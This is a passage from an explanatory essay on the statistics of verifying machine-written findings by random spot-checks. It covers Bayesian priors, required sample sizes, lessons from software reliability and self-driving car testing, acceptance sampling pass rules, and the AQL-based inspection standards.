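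This starting assumption is called the *prior*. The calculation multiplies the prior probability of each number of wrong items by the chance that such a list would have produced the observed sample. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example of the 1,000 lists, the prior was a 90% chance of 150 wrong findings and a 10% chance of 10, and the calculation gave an 11% probability that a list with a clean sample was bad.

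Usually nobody knows how common bad lists are. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez use a uniform prior, which makes every number of wrong records equally probable. They argue that this choice is neutral because a systematic fault, such as a badly applied recoding program, could make any number of records wrong. For a database of 300 records, their method requires 50 clean checks before the company may make its claim, or 77 checks if one of them finds an error. The hypergeometric bound also requires 50 checks when the sample is clean.

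The two methods also agree for the 10,000 findings. A uniform prior gives each possible number of wrong findings, from 0 to 10,000, a probability of 1/10,001. After 300 clean checks, the probability that at most 96 findings are wrong is 94.9%, and the probability that at most 97 are wrong is 95.1%. The Bayesian bound is therefore also 97, and someone who accepts the uniform prior may say there is a 95% probability that no more than 97 findings are wrong.

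The Bayesian method also gives the probability that the next finding drawn will be wrong. With a uniform prior and *k* errors in *n* checks, this probability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 300 checks with no errors, it is 1/302, or 0.33%, so we would expect about 32 of the 9,700 unchecked findings to be wrong, a third of the upper bound.

### How the prior drives the answer

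A uniform prior is less neutral than it may look, because it implies that, before any checks, the list was as likely to be more than half wrong as less than half wrong. Few people would pay experts to check findings from a machine they thought was that unreliable. Statisticians have proposed several other priors to represent ignorance, and these give quite different bounds when the sample has no errors.

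Most of them belong to the beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts like imaginary earlier checks that found *a* wrong findings and *b* correct ones, and the results of real checks are added to these counts. The counts need not be whole numbers. The Jeffreys prior uses half a wrong finding and half a correct one. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes a third of each. The table shows what 300 checks that find no errors in a very long list imply under these priors, and under two that use experience with earlier lists.

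| Prior | Expected error rate before the check | Expected error rate after 300 clean checks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys: Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Kerman: Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 50% | 0.11% | 0.49% |
| Good record: Beta(1, 300) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Poor record: Beta(4, 196) | 2% | 0.80% | 1.55% |

The first three priors are all meant to represent ignorance, yet the highest bound is twice the lowest. Checking more findings lowers all three bounds but leaves their ratio almost unchanged, since each is a constant divided by roughly *n*. Kerman explains that when a sample has no errors, the prior alone determines the shape of the answer relative to the sample size. Beta(0, 0), which is worth no imaginary checks, gives no usable answer for a clean sample.

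Statisticians disagree about which of these priors should be the default. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen favour the uniform prior, one of only two common choices that reproduce the rule of three. Kerman reports that their 2008 paper, *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, criticised priors worth less than one imaginary check of each kind because they influence the answer too much. Kerman objects that the uniform prior is also biased, since after one error in a large sample it gives a 74% probability that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Kerman's own prior brings this close to 50%, but that advantage disappears when there are no errors. For a certificate based on a clean sample, the uniform prior is the safest of the three because it gives the highest bound.

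Giving a perfect list its own prior probability has an even stronger effect. With a uniform prior, 300 clean checks leave only a 3% probability that all 10,000 findings are correct. If the owner instead starts with a 50% probability that the list is perfect and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible numbers of wrong findings, the same 300 checks raise the probability of a perfect list to 99.7%. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) traces this kind of prior back to Jeffreys, more than a century ago. It is reasonable for a question such as whether a law of nature has exceptions. For 10,000 separate findings that a machine wrote, a 50% prior probability of perfection would need a strong justification, because nearly all of the 99.7% would come from that assumption.

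Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when a sample has no errors, so analysts should use what they know. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a contrast agent used to make organs easier to see on a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start by assuming that the new agent is probably similar to the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. Their upper bound after 167 patients is 0.11%.

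That is a sixteenfold difference from the same data, and most of it comes from the assumption that the two agents are similar. The equivalent for machine-written findings would be to assume that a new model is about as reliable as the previous one. A developer might have good evidence for this, but a buyer might want the check to test it.

### The case for each approach

The exact bound holds whatever the true number of wrong findings is, and people can use it without agreeing on a prior. This matters when the person making the claim benefits from a low error rate. A developer who chose the "good record" prior could halve the bound without checking any more findings, and a buyer might have no way to tell whether the developer's record justified that prior. The buyer can look at any earlier results from the developer separately.

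The Bayesian approach is more useful for decisions about wasted time. If each wrong finding wastes 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the owner of a list with a clean sample needs to know how many errors to expect. A uniform prior gives 32 expected errors, or 32,000 wasted hours. Using the upper bound of 97 errors would triple that figure and might lead the owner to run checks that take more time than they save. With the "poor record" prior, the expected waste is about 78,000 hours, so the owner should try several priors before deciding.

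A cautious bound on an error rate can understate a risk when it is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate gives a probability of about 2% that Casey had the disorder, while a Bayesian estimate of that rate gives about 5%. The rule of three sets the false-alarm rate higher, which makes a false alarm seem more likely and the danger to Casey seem smaller.

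Upper bounds also become too pessimistic when added together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. Suppose two lists of 10,000 findings each have 300 clean checks. The 95% upper bound for each list is 97 wrong findings, which adds up to 194. But if each list had 97 wrong findings, both samples would be clean only about 0.3% of the time. The exact 95% bound for the two lists together is 98. A claim about several lists should therefore use a single bound calculated from the combined samples, provided each list received its proper share of the checks.

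## How many checks are needed as the tolerable error rate shrinks

Someone planning a spot-check usually knows the tolerable error rate and needs the sample size. The rule of three also gives this sample size, which is about 3 divided by the tolerable error rate, provided the checks find no errors. The table gives the exact numbers at 95% confidence and the working time if each check takes an expert ten hours.

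| Tolerable error rate | Clean checks, very long list | Expert hours | Clean checks, list of 10,000 | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 59 | 590 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 291 | 2,910 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 2,383 | 23,830 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 59,900 | 3,930 | 39,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 299,560 | 7,764 | 77,640 |

The 10,000 findings need fewer checks because a large sample covers much of the list. The reduction is small at tolerable error rates of 5% and 1% but large at 0.01%. Even then, the work takes 77,640 hours, compared with 100,000 hours for checking every finding.

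The 0.05% row corresponds to the earlier limit of five wrong findings in the list, which applied to a conclusion resting on 100 findings. Showing that the list meets this limit takes 3,930 checks that find no errors. The team of three that could finish 300 checks in six months would need six and a half years.

All these numbers are minimums, because they assume that the checkers find no errors.

### Why a lower error rate costs more than higher confidence

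If 1% of a long list is wrong, a random sample of 299 contains about three errors on average and has about a 5% chance of containing none. If errors are ten times rarer, the sample must be about ten times as large to contain three on average and keep the same 5% chance of containing none. AI graders may make each check cheaper, but they don't reduce the number of checks needed.

Higher confidence costs much less:

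| Tolerable error rate | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

If 1% of a list is wrong, every 230 further checks make a clean sample, one with no errors, about ten times less likely. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes 2.3 times as many checks, 688 in total, and makes a misleading clean sample 50 times less likely. At 95% confidence, the same 688 checks would only lower the bound on the error rate from 1% to 0.43%.

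Raising an already high confidence level takes relatively few extra checks, but it reduces only the risk of an unlucky sample. If there is a 1% chance that someone drew the sample from an outdated copy of the list, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence makes the claim only slightly more reliable.

### Promising a rate or promising a number

About 300 checks that find no errors are enough to support a claim that at most 1% of the findings are wrong, however long the list is. If the claim is that fewer than ten findings are wrong, the number of checks needed grows with the list.

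| Findings on the list | Wrong findings still possible after 300 clean checks | Clean checks to rule out ten or more | Clean checks to rule out even one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 258 | 951 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 2,588 | 9,501 |
| 100,000 | 992 | 25,886 | 95,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,934 | 258,865 | 950,001 |

To rule out ten or more wrong findings with 95% confidence, experts have to check about 26% of the list, however long it is. If ten findings are wrong, the sample is clean only when all ten are in the unchecked part. When that part is a share *u* of a long list, the chance of this is about *u*^10, which falls to 5% when *u* is 74%. For a single wrong finding the chance is *u*, so experts have to check just over 95% of the list.

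Suppose a company publishes 10,000 findings this year and a million next year. About 300 checks each year are enough to support a promise about the error rate. Supporting a promise that fewer than ten findings are wrong each year would take 25,880 expert hours this year and 2.6 million next year.

Higher confidence also requires many more checks when the guarantee allows very few errors. At 99% confidence, ruling out ten or more errors requires checking 37% of the list, and ruling out even one requires checking more than 99%. Sampling is then hardly worthwhile. After 9,501 clean checks, checking the remaining 499 findings would take another 4,990 hours and eliminate sampling error.

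### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Engineers who build computers for aircraft met this problem decades ago. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most frequently quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. This is less strict than it may look, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and an aircraft has many systems.

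Here, the equivalent of the list is every hour the software will ever run, so testers can't check most of it in advance. The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing would take. They assumed that the software fails with the same small probability on every input, and that testers see only whether each output is right. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours.

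The average wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a failure-free test must run three times as long to give 95% confidence, which is 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli reach the same figure for a test that can distinguish the system from one that is ten times worse.

One possible way around the problem is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are the hardest to find. Repairing a list of findings after each sample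 has the same difficulty.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, let the versions vote, and multiply their failure rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours, because some inputs are hard for every team. A century of testing would then have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the failures were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

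Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a month and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops to 16 days. They add that testers must work out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Judging whether the answers are right is nearly all the work of checking machine-written findings.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If the failure rate is constant and the observer has no useful prior knowledge of it, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Testers would therefore need to run a system for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance that it will run for another billion.

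With the uniform prior from the previous section, the chance that the next *m* findings are all correct after *n* clean checks is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean checks, there is a 50% chance that the next 301 findings are all correct and a 75% chance that the next 100 are. Raising the chance for 100 findings to 95% takes 1,899 clean checks. This is about half of the 3,930 in the first table because the calculation averages over possible error rates, weighted by the prior. The guarantee from 3,930 checks does not depend on a prior.

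In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can certify depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Some readers had taken the earlier results to mean that the limit was a fixed figure, such as one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt could then be whether the software that judges the results is correct. Similarly, if checks of machine-written findings became cheap, the accuracy of the checkers would matter more to a buyer than the size of the sample.

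### Fatality-free miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the cars and roads do not change.

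It also assumes that nobody dies during the test, which is unlikely if the car is only about as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

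Rates of common events take far less testing to verify. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that the cars do no worse, and the fleet could drive that far in a month. Someone checking the 10,000 findings can likewise measure the rate of minor errors quickly and still know little about rare critical ones.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, criticized the fleet of 100 cars on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked how to decide whether to allow mass use, whereas data from 100,000 cars on the road would show whether a decision already made had been right. Publishing unchecked findings and waiting for readers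 to report mistakes has the same drawback, since the mistakes can harm readers before they are found.

### Letting earlier evidence reduce the number

None of these calculations uses what people knew before the test. Strigini objects that this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it. The owner of the 10,000 findings may also have good reasons to trust the machine that wrote them.

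A full Bayesian prior can include such reasons, but it also requires opinions that nobody can defend in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires an expert to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is below this level". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a simple case with one such claim in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

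Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Suppose the developers aimed for an error rate *g*, an expert has confidence *θ* that they achieved it, and the tolerable rate *p* is higher than *g*. After *n* clean checks, the lowest confidence in a rate of at most *p* that is compatible with the expert's statement is

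*θ*(1 − *g*)^n / [*θ*(1 − *g*)^n + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^n]

The worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *g* and the rest of the probability just above *p*, where the product is barely unacceptable and a misleading clean sample is most likely.

Someone who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The 95% here is a Bayesian degree of belief, whereas Kalra and Paddock's 95% is an ordinary confidence level.

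The same formula applies to a long list of findings with a tolerable error rate of 1%, if the developers aimed for 0.01%:

| Prior confidence that at most 0.01% are wrong | Clean checks for 95% confidence that at most 1% are wrong | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 517 | 5,170 |
| 50% | 296 | 2,960 |
| 90% | 76 | 760 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An expert who starts out 50% confident in the conclusion needs almost the same number of checks as the ordinary method, while one who starts out 95% confident needs none because that prior opinion is already enough to support the conclusion.

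### How much of the confidence comes from the sample

In the row for 90%, the sample contributes little. On their own, 76 clean checks give an upper bound of 3.9% on the error rate. This clean result is about twice as likely if 0.01% of the list is wrong as if 1% is wrong, so it raises the odds in the owner's favour from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1. With the same checks, a buyer who starts at 50% ends at 68%, and one who starts at 10% ends at 19%.

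The imbalance grows as the requirement gets stricter. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One prior that would lead an observer to give it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours already put that chance at 46% before the test.

The 90% therefore needs evidence, and building a track record takes many checks. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule of succession to development methods: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. Here, a success would be an earlier list of 10,000 findings with at most one wrong, and confirming that by sampling takes 7,764 clean checks per list. The owner would need 62,112 earlier checks to avoid 223 checks now. This makes sense only if the earlier evidence already exists for another reason, for example because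 people have used the old lists heavily for years.

A record also loses value when the machine changes. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough for the claim above, and then receives a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed in total. It can need more because the assessor has only a comparison with the first version, whereas there was direct evidence that the first version met its goal. AI developers update their models often, so an owner who relies on an older model's record should likewise expect to need more checks.

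Computer-checked proofs could supply much stronger evidence than a track record. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Lean code alone does not justify high prior confidence either, because in about 13% of cases in OpenAI's release the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

The shape of the prior can also reduce the number of checks required without evidence to support the reduction. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free runs justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks. A uniform prior requires 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range, the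 requirement rose to 46,861. The uniform prior therefore requires about 90% fewer runs, entirely because of its smooth shape within those ranges, which few assessors could defend.

A single failure can reverse the saving. With 90% prior confidence in the goal and one death during testing, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles for a claim that takes 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. Testing without failures supports the belief that the goal has been met, but a failure is strong evidence against it, and the worst-case prior then helps little. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test runs, because the expert has stated no opinion about rates below the goal.

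The type of each earlier failure also matters. A monitor in a self-driving car can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake in danger, but some records show only that it was wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An error count from earlier lists could similarly mislead a buyer if it mixes outdated citations with false theorems.

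An owner who wants earlier evidence to count can publish both the upper bound from the random sample alone and the confidence that results from adding a stated prior. With 76 clean checks, the upper bound is 3.9%. A buyer who accepts the owner's prior of 90% can use the confidence figure, and anyone else can put their own prior into the formula.

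## Setting a pass rule before checking begins

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the experts find no errors, but samples from very good lists often contain one. If 0.1% of a long list is wrong, 299 random checks will find at least one error about a quarter of the time. As with the definition of an error, it is safer to decide before seeing the results whether a list with errors in its sample is still good enough.

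A *pass rule*, set before checking begins, consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. Experts check *n* random findings, and the list passes if at most *c* of them are wrong.

### Two rules that stop the same bad list

If users will tolerate an error rate of 1%, one possible rule is to check 299 findings and allow no errors. Another is to check 630 and allow up to two. The table shows how often a long list would pass each rule.

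| True error rate | 299 checks, no errors allowed | 630 checks, two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A list with a 1% error rate passes each rule about one time in twenty, so both rules protect a buyer equally well against such a list. The larger check is less likely to fail a good list. A list with a 0.1% error rate, ten times better than required, fails the smaller check about one time in four and the larger one about one time in forty. The 331 extra checks take 3,310 expert hours and mainly benefit the owner of a good list.

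Quality engineers plot the chance of passing against the true error rate and call the result the *operating characteristic curve*. The chance that a bad list passes is the *consumer's risk*, and the chance that a good list fails is the *producer's risk*. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives 10% as the customary consumer's risk and 5% as the customary producer's risk. A consumer's risk of 5% corresponds to the 95% confidence level used so far. Any sample that passes either of the two rules above gives an exact upper bound of at most 1% on the list's error rate.

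Both rules fail many acceptable lists. A list with an error rate of 0.5%, well within the tolerable rate, fails the larger check 61% of the time. Only a check of the whole list would pass every list below 1% and stop every list above it, and the number of items to check rises steeply as a rule gets closer to that ideal. In an example from the textbook chapter, a buyer wants to pass batches of 500 items with 5% defective and stop those with 15% defective. Checking 51 items and allowing five defects comes close to the risks of a wrong decision that the buyer set. If the buyer also wants to stop batches with 8% defective, with the same risks, the sample grows to 226 items, nearly half the batch.

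### Computing the two numbers

A planner has to choose an error rate at which a list should usually pass, a rate at which it should usually fail, and the acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each. For the 10,000 findings, suppose a list with 0.1% wrong should pass at least 95% of the time and a list with 1% wrong should pass at most 5% of the time.

Klie and colleagues describe a search that William Guenther published in 1969. Starting with *c* = 0, the planner finds the fewest checks that give the bad list at most a 5% chance of passing, then the most checks that still give the good list at least a 95% chance. If the first number is larger than the second, no sample size works for that *c*, and the planner tries the next value.

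| Errors allowed (c) | Fewest checks to stop the 1% list | Most checks that still pass the 0.1% list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 51 |
| 1 | 473 | 355 |
| 2 | 628 | 818 |

The search ends at *c* = 2, where any sample size from 628 to 818 meets both requirements. The rule with 630 checks rounds up from 628. In a spreadsheet, BINOM.DIST(2, 630, 0.01, TRUE) gives the chance that a long list passes when 1% of its findings are wrong. For a short list, HYPGEOM.DIST(c, n, D, N, TRUE) gives the chance of passing when *D* of the *N* findings are wrong.

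This procedure doesn't specify how to set the two risks. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Anders Hald (1978) calls setting them by convention a "last resort" and says they should depend on the length of the list and the costs.

The amount of checking each rule requires can considerably change which rule to choose. Suppose experts check every failed list in full, and the machine's true error rate is 0.1%. For a list of 10,000 findings, the average number of checks is then the sample size plus the number of findings outside the sample multiplied by the chance that the list fails.

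| Errors allowed (c) | Checks in the sample | Chance that a 0.1% list fails | Average checks per list, including failed lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 2,807 |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% | 1,255 |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | 871 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 847 |
| 4 | 913 | 0.2% | 935 |

All five rules stop a list with a 1% error rate equally well. The rule with the smallest sample takes by far the most expert time, because it sends a quarter of good lists to a full check. The rule that allows three errors takes the least, about 8,500 expert hours per list, compared with 28,000 for the rule that allows none. An owner who withholds failed lists instead of fully checking them wastes good findings, and would have to put a value on those findings to compare the rules.

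### From Bell Laboratories to the current standards

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories used this kind of calculation from the start. They published their method in 1929 and a fuller set of tables in 1941. Users looked up the quality they normally received and the protection they wanted to find the rule that required the fewest inspections on average, counting the full inspection of every failed batch.

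The method became famous through its use in testing wartime ammunition. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have led to disaster in battle, according to the statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute. The American military turned its wartime tables into a standard called MIL-STD-105, which companies around the world adopted. The standard was revised in 1950, 1958, 1961, 1963 and 1989 and cancelled in 1995, according to Quality Magazine, after which civilian bodies continued with their own versions.

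Two of these are in wide use. The American standard, Z1.4, comes from the American Society for Quality (ASQ) and the national standards institute ANSI. ASQ (2018) lists the 2003 edition, reaffirmed in 2018, as current. The international standard is ISO 2859-1. Its third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. According to ISO, the new edition adds procedures for skipping some batches, and the standard covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts. Anyone buying it should look for corrections, since Quality Magazine (2026) reported in April that ISO's editors had introduced several errors into the approved draft.

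### What an acceptance quality limit promises

Both standards have the user choose an *acceptance quality limit* (AQL). Under these standards, "passed inspection at an AQL of 1%" does not mean that at most 1% of a list is wrong, though a reader will probably take it that way.

CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, defines the AQL as the worst average error rate that a buyer will tolerate from a production process. It used to be called the "acceptable quality level", but standards bodies changed the name because people took it to mean that errors up to that level were fine. Under the tables, a batch at the limit usually passes. Malik's doctoral thesis, *Acceptance Sampling* (1985), puts the chance at more than 88% for the equivalent British standards.

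In CQE Academy's example from Z1.4, a batch of 5,000 items with an AQL of 1% requires 200 checks and passes with five or fewer errors. The 10,000 findings fall in the same size class, so the same rule would apply.

| True error rate | Chance of passing with 200 checks and five errors allowed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 6% |

A list whose error rate is three times the stated limit passes almost half the time. A list still passes with five errors in the sample, which means that 2.5% of the checked findings are wrong and the exact 95% upper bound on the list's error rate is 5.2%. The limit protects producers whose error rate is 1% or lower from having their work rejected by bad luck. Users need to know the error rate at which a list has only a 5% or 10% chance of passing, and a certificate that gives only the AQL omits it.

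The 2026 edition of the standards instead aims to protect buyers by using the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches to keep the producer's average at the limit or better, while capping the risk from an occasional poor batch (ISO, 2026). This can work for a factory that ships every week and loses money on each rejected batch. The pressure has no effect on somebody who publishes a single list of 10,000 findings.

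### A test on labeled data

For labeled training data, Klie and colleagues compared acceptance sampling with the more usual approach of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They used two sets of requirements. The strict set allowed a 1% risk of rejecting a batch with 1% wrong labels and a 10% risk of accepting one with 3%, and the confidence interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point. The relaxed set allowed a 5% risk of rejecting a batch with 2% wrong labels and a 20% risk of accepting one with 5%, and the interval had to be accurate to within two percentage points.

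They calculated that acceptance sampling could cut the number of checks by almost half for batches of 1,000 items. They also simulated 1,000 inspections of each of two public data sets whose errors other researchers had already counted. One has 3,380 sentences in which annotators had marked names, 6.4% of them wrongly. The other has 24,799 film reviews labeled as positive or negative, 2.0% of them wrongly.

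| Data and requirements | Confidence interval | Acceptance sampling, fixed sample | Acceptance sampling, stopping early (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| Sentences, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| Film reviews, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| Film reviews, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

Most of the saving comes from stopping as soon as the result is clear (covered in a later section). The saving is largest for the sentences, where errors are so common that about 90 checks are usually enough to fail the data. With a fixed sample, acceptance sampling saves about 30% at best, and in one case it needs more checks than the confidence interval does. The figure of 305 checks in that case somewhat overstates what the method needs, because Guenther's search gives a sample of about 225 for the relaxed requirements on a long list.

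The verdicts were as expected. The sentences almost always failed. The film reviews mostly passed the relaxed requirements but had mixed results under the strict ones, where their error rate lies between the rate that should pass and the rate that should fail.

Klie and colleagues describe confidence intervals and pass rules as giving the same statistical guarantees. But a confidence interval estimates the error rate, so buyers with different tolerable rates can all use it, while a pass rule gives only a yes-or-no result. They also mistakenly write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good level with a probability equal to the consumer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. The chance that a passed batch is bad also depends on how common bad batches are, as the example of the 1,000 lists showed.

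### Batch after batch from one machine

Suppose the machine writes a new list of 10,000 findings every few months, and experts check 299 from each list and reject any list in which they find an error. The findings readers eventually receive depend on what happens to the rejected lists.

If experts check every failed list completely and correct all its errors, and also correct any errors in the samples, the only wrong findings left are in the unchecked parts of lists that passed. For a machine with error rate *p*, the average error rate after this process is

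*p* × (chance of passing) × (*N* − *n*)/*N*

As the machine's error rate rises, the released findings at first contain more errors. Beyond a certain point they contain fewer, because so many lists fail the spot-check and get fully corrected.

| Machine's error rate | Lists that pass | Average error rate after correction | Average checks per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.07% | 2,807 |
| 0.33% | 37% | 0.12% | 6,425 |
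| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 9,519 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 9,977 |

The highest value in the third column is the *average outgoing quality limit*. With no errors allowed, the chance of passing is about e^(−*np*), so the average error rate is roughly *p* × e^(−*np*). This is largest when *p* is 1/*n*, where the chance of passing is 1/e, or 37%, so the limit is about 0.37/*n*. For 299 checks that is 0.12%, or 12 wrong findings per list. The rule that allows two errors in 630 checks has a higher limit, about 0.20%, because fewer lists fail and get fully corrected.

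The owner can therefore promise an average error rate of at most 0.12% without knowing anything about the machine. That limit is an eighth of the one a clean sample of 299 gives for a single list. But if the machine's error rate is 0.33%, keeping the promise requires experts to make about 6,400 checks per list, which takes 64,000 hours.

The promise also applies only to the average. If the machine's error rate is 1%, one list in twenty passes with about 97 wrong findings, and the other 19 reach readers with none. Hald explains that Dodge and Romig designed this limit for factories that mix inspected batches in a common storeroom. ASTM, another standards body, likewise recommends such plans where average quality after inspection matters more than the quality of each batch. This is true of findings that end up in one large database, but a customer who buys a single list needs a rule that limits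 the errors in that list.

None of this applies if the owner merely withholds failed lists. Withholding helps only when some lists have higher underlying error rates than others. Suppose the machine gets 1% of its findings wrong, at random, on every list. One list in twenty passes by luck, and the unchecked part of that list has the same 1% error rate as the lists the owner withheld.

### Changing the rule after a run of results

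The standards use results from earlier batches to decide how strictly to check the next one. According to CQE Academy, checking under Z1.4 starts with a "normal" rule and becomes tighter when two of five consecutive batches fail. The normal rule returns after five passes in a row. After ten passes in a row, the buyer may move to smaller samples if production is steady and errors have been few enough. After five consecutive failures under the tighter rule, sampling stops, and inspectors check everything until the producer has fixed the process.

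For batches of 2,000 findings and an AQL of 1.5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a normal rule of 125 checks with five errors allowed. The tighter rule allows only three errors, and the reduced one needs only 50 checks. A machine with an error rate of 3%, twice the AQL, passes the normal rule 83% of the time but the tighter one only 48% of the time. By the chapter's formula for the long run, leaving aside the provision for stopping, about four-fifths of this machine's batches would be checked under the tighter rule, and 54% of all its batches would pass. A machine exactly at the AQL would pass 99% of the time.

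Brown and Rutemiller report in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme* that some producers, particularly Japanese manufacturers, criticized the switching rules as too severe on batches of acceptable quality.

For AI systems, the slowness of the rules is probably the more serious problem. By the same formula, a machine with an error rate of 3% produces about 16 batches on average before two failures come close enough together to trigger the tighter rule. At one batch a month, this takes more than a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. A machine with an error rate of 5% triggers the tighter rule after about three batches.

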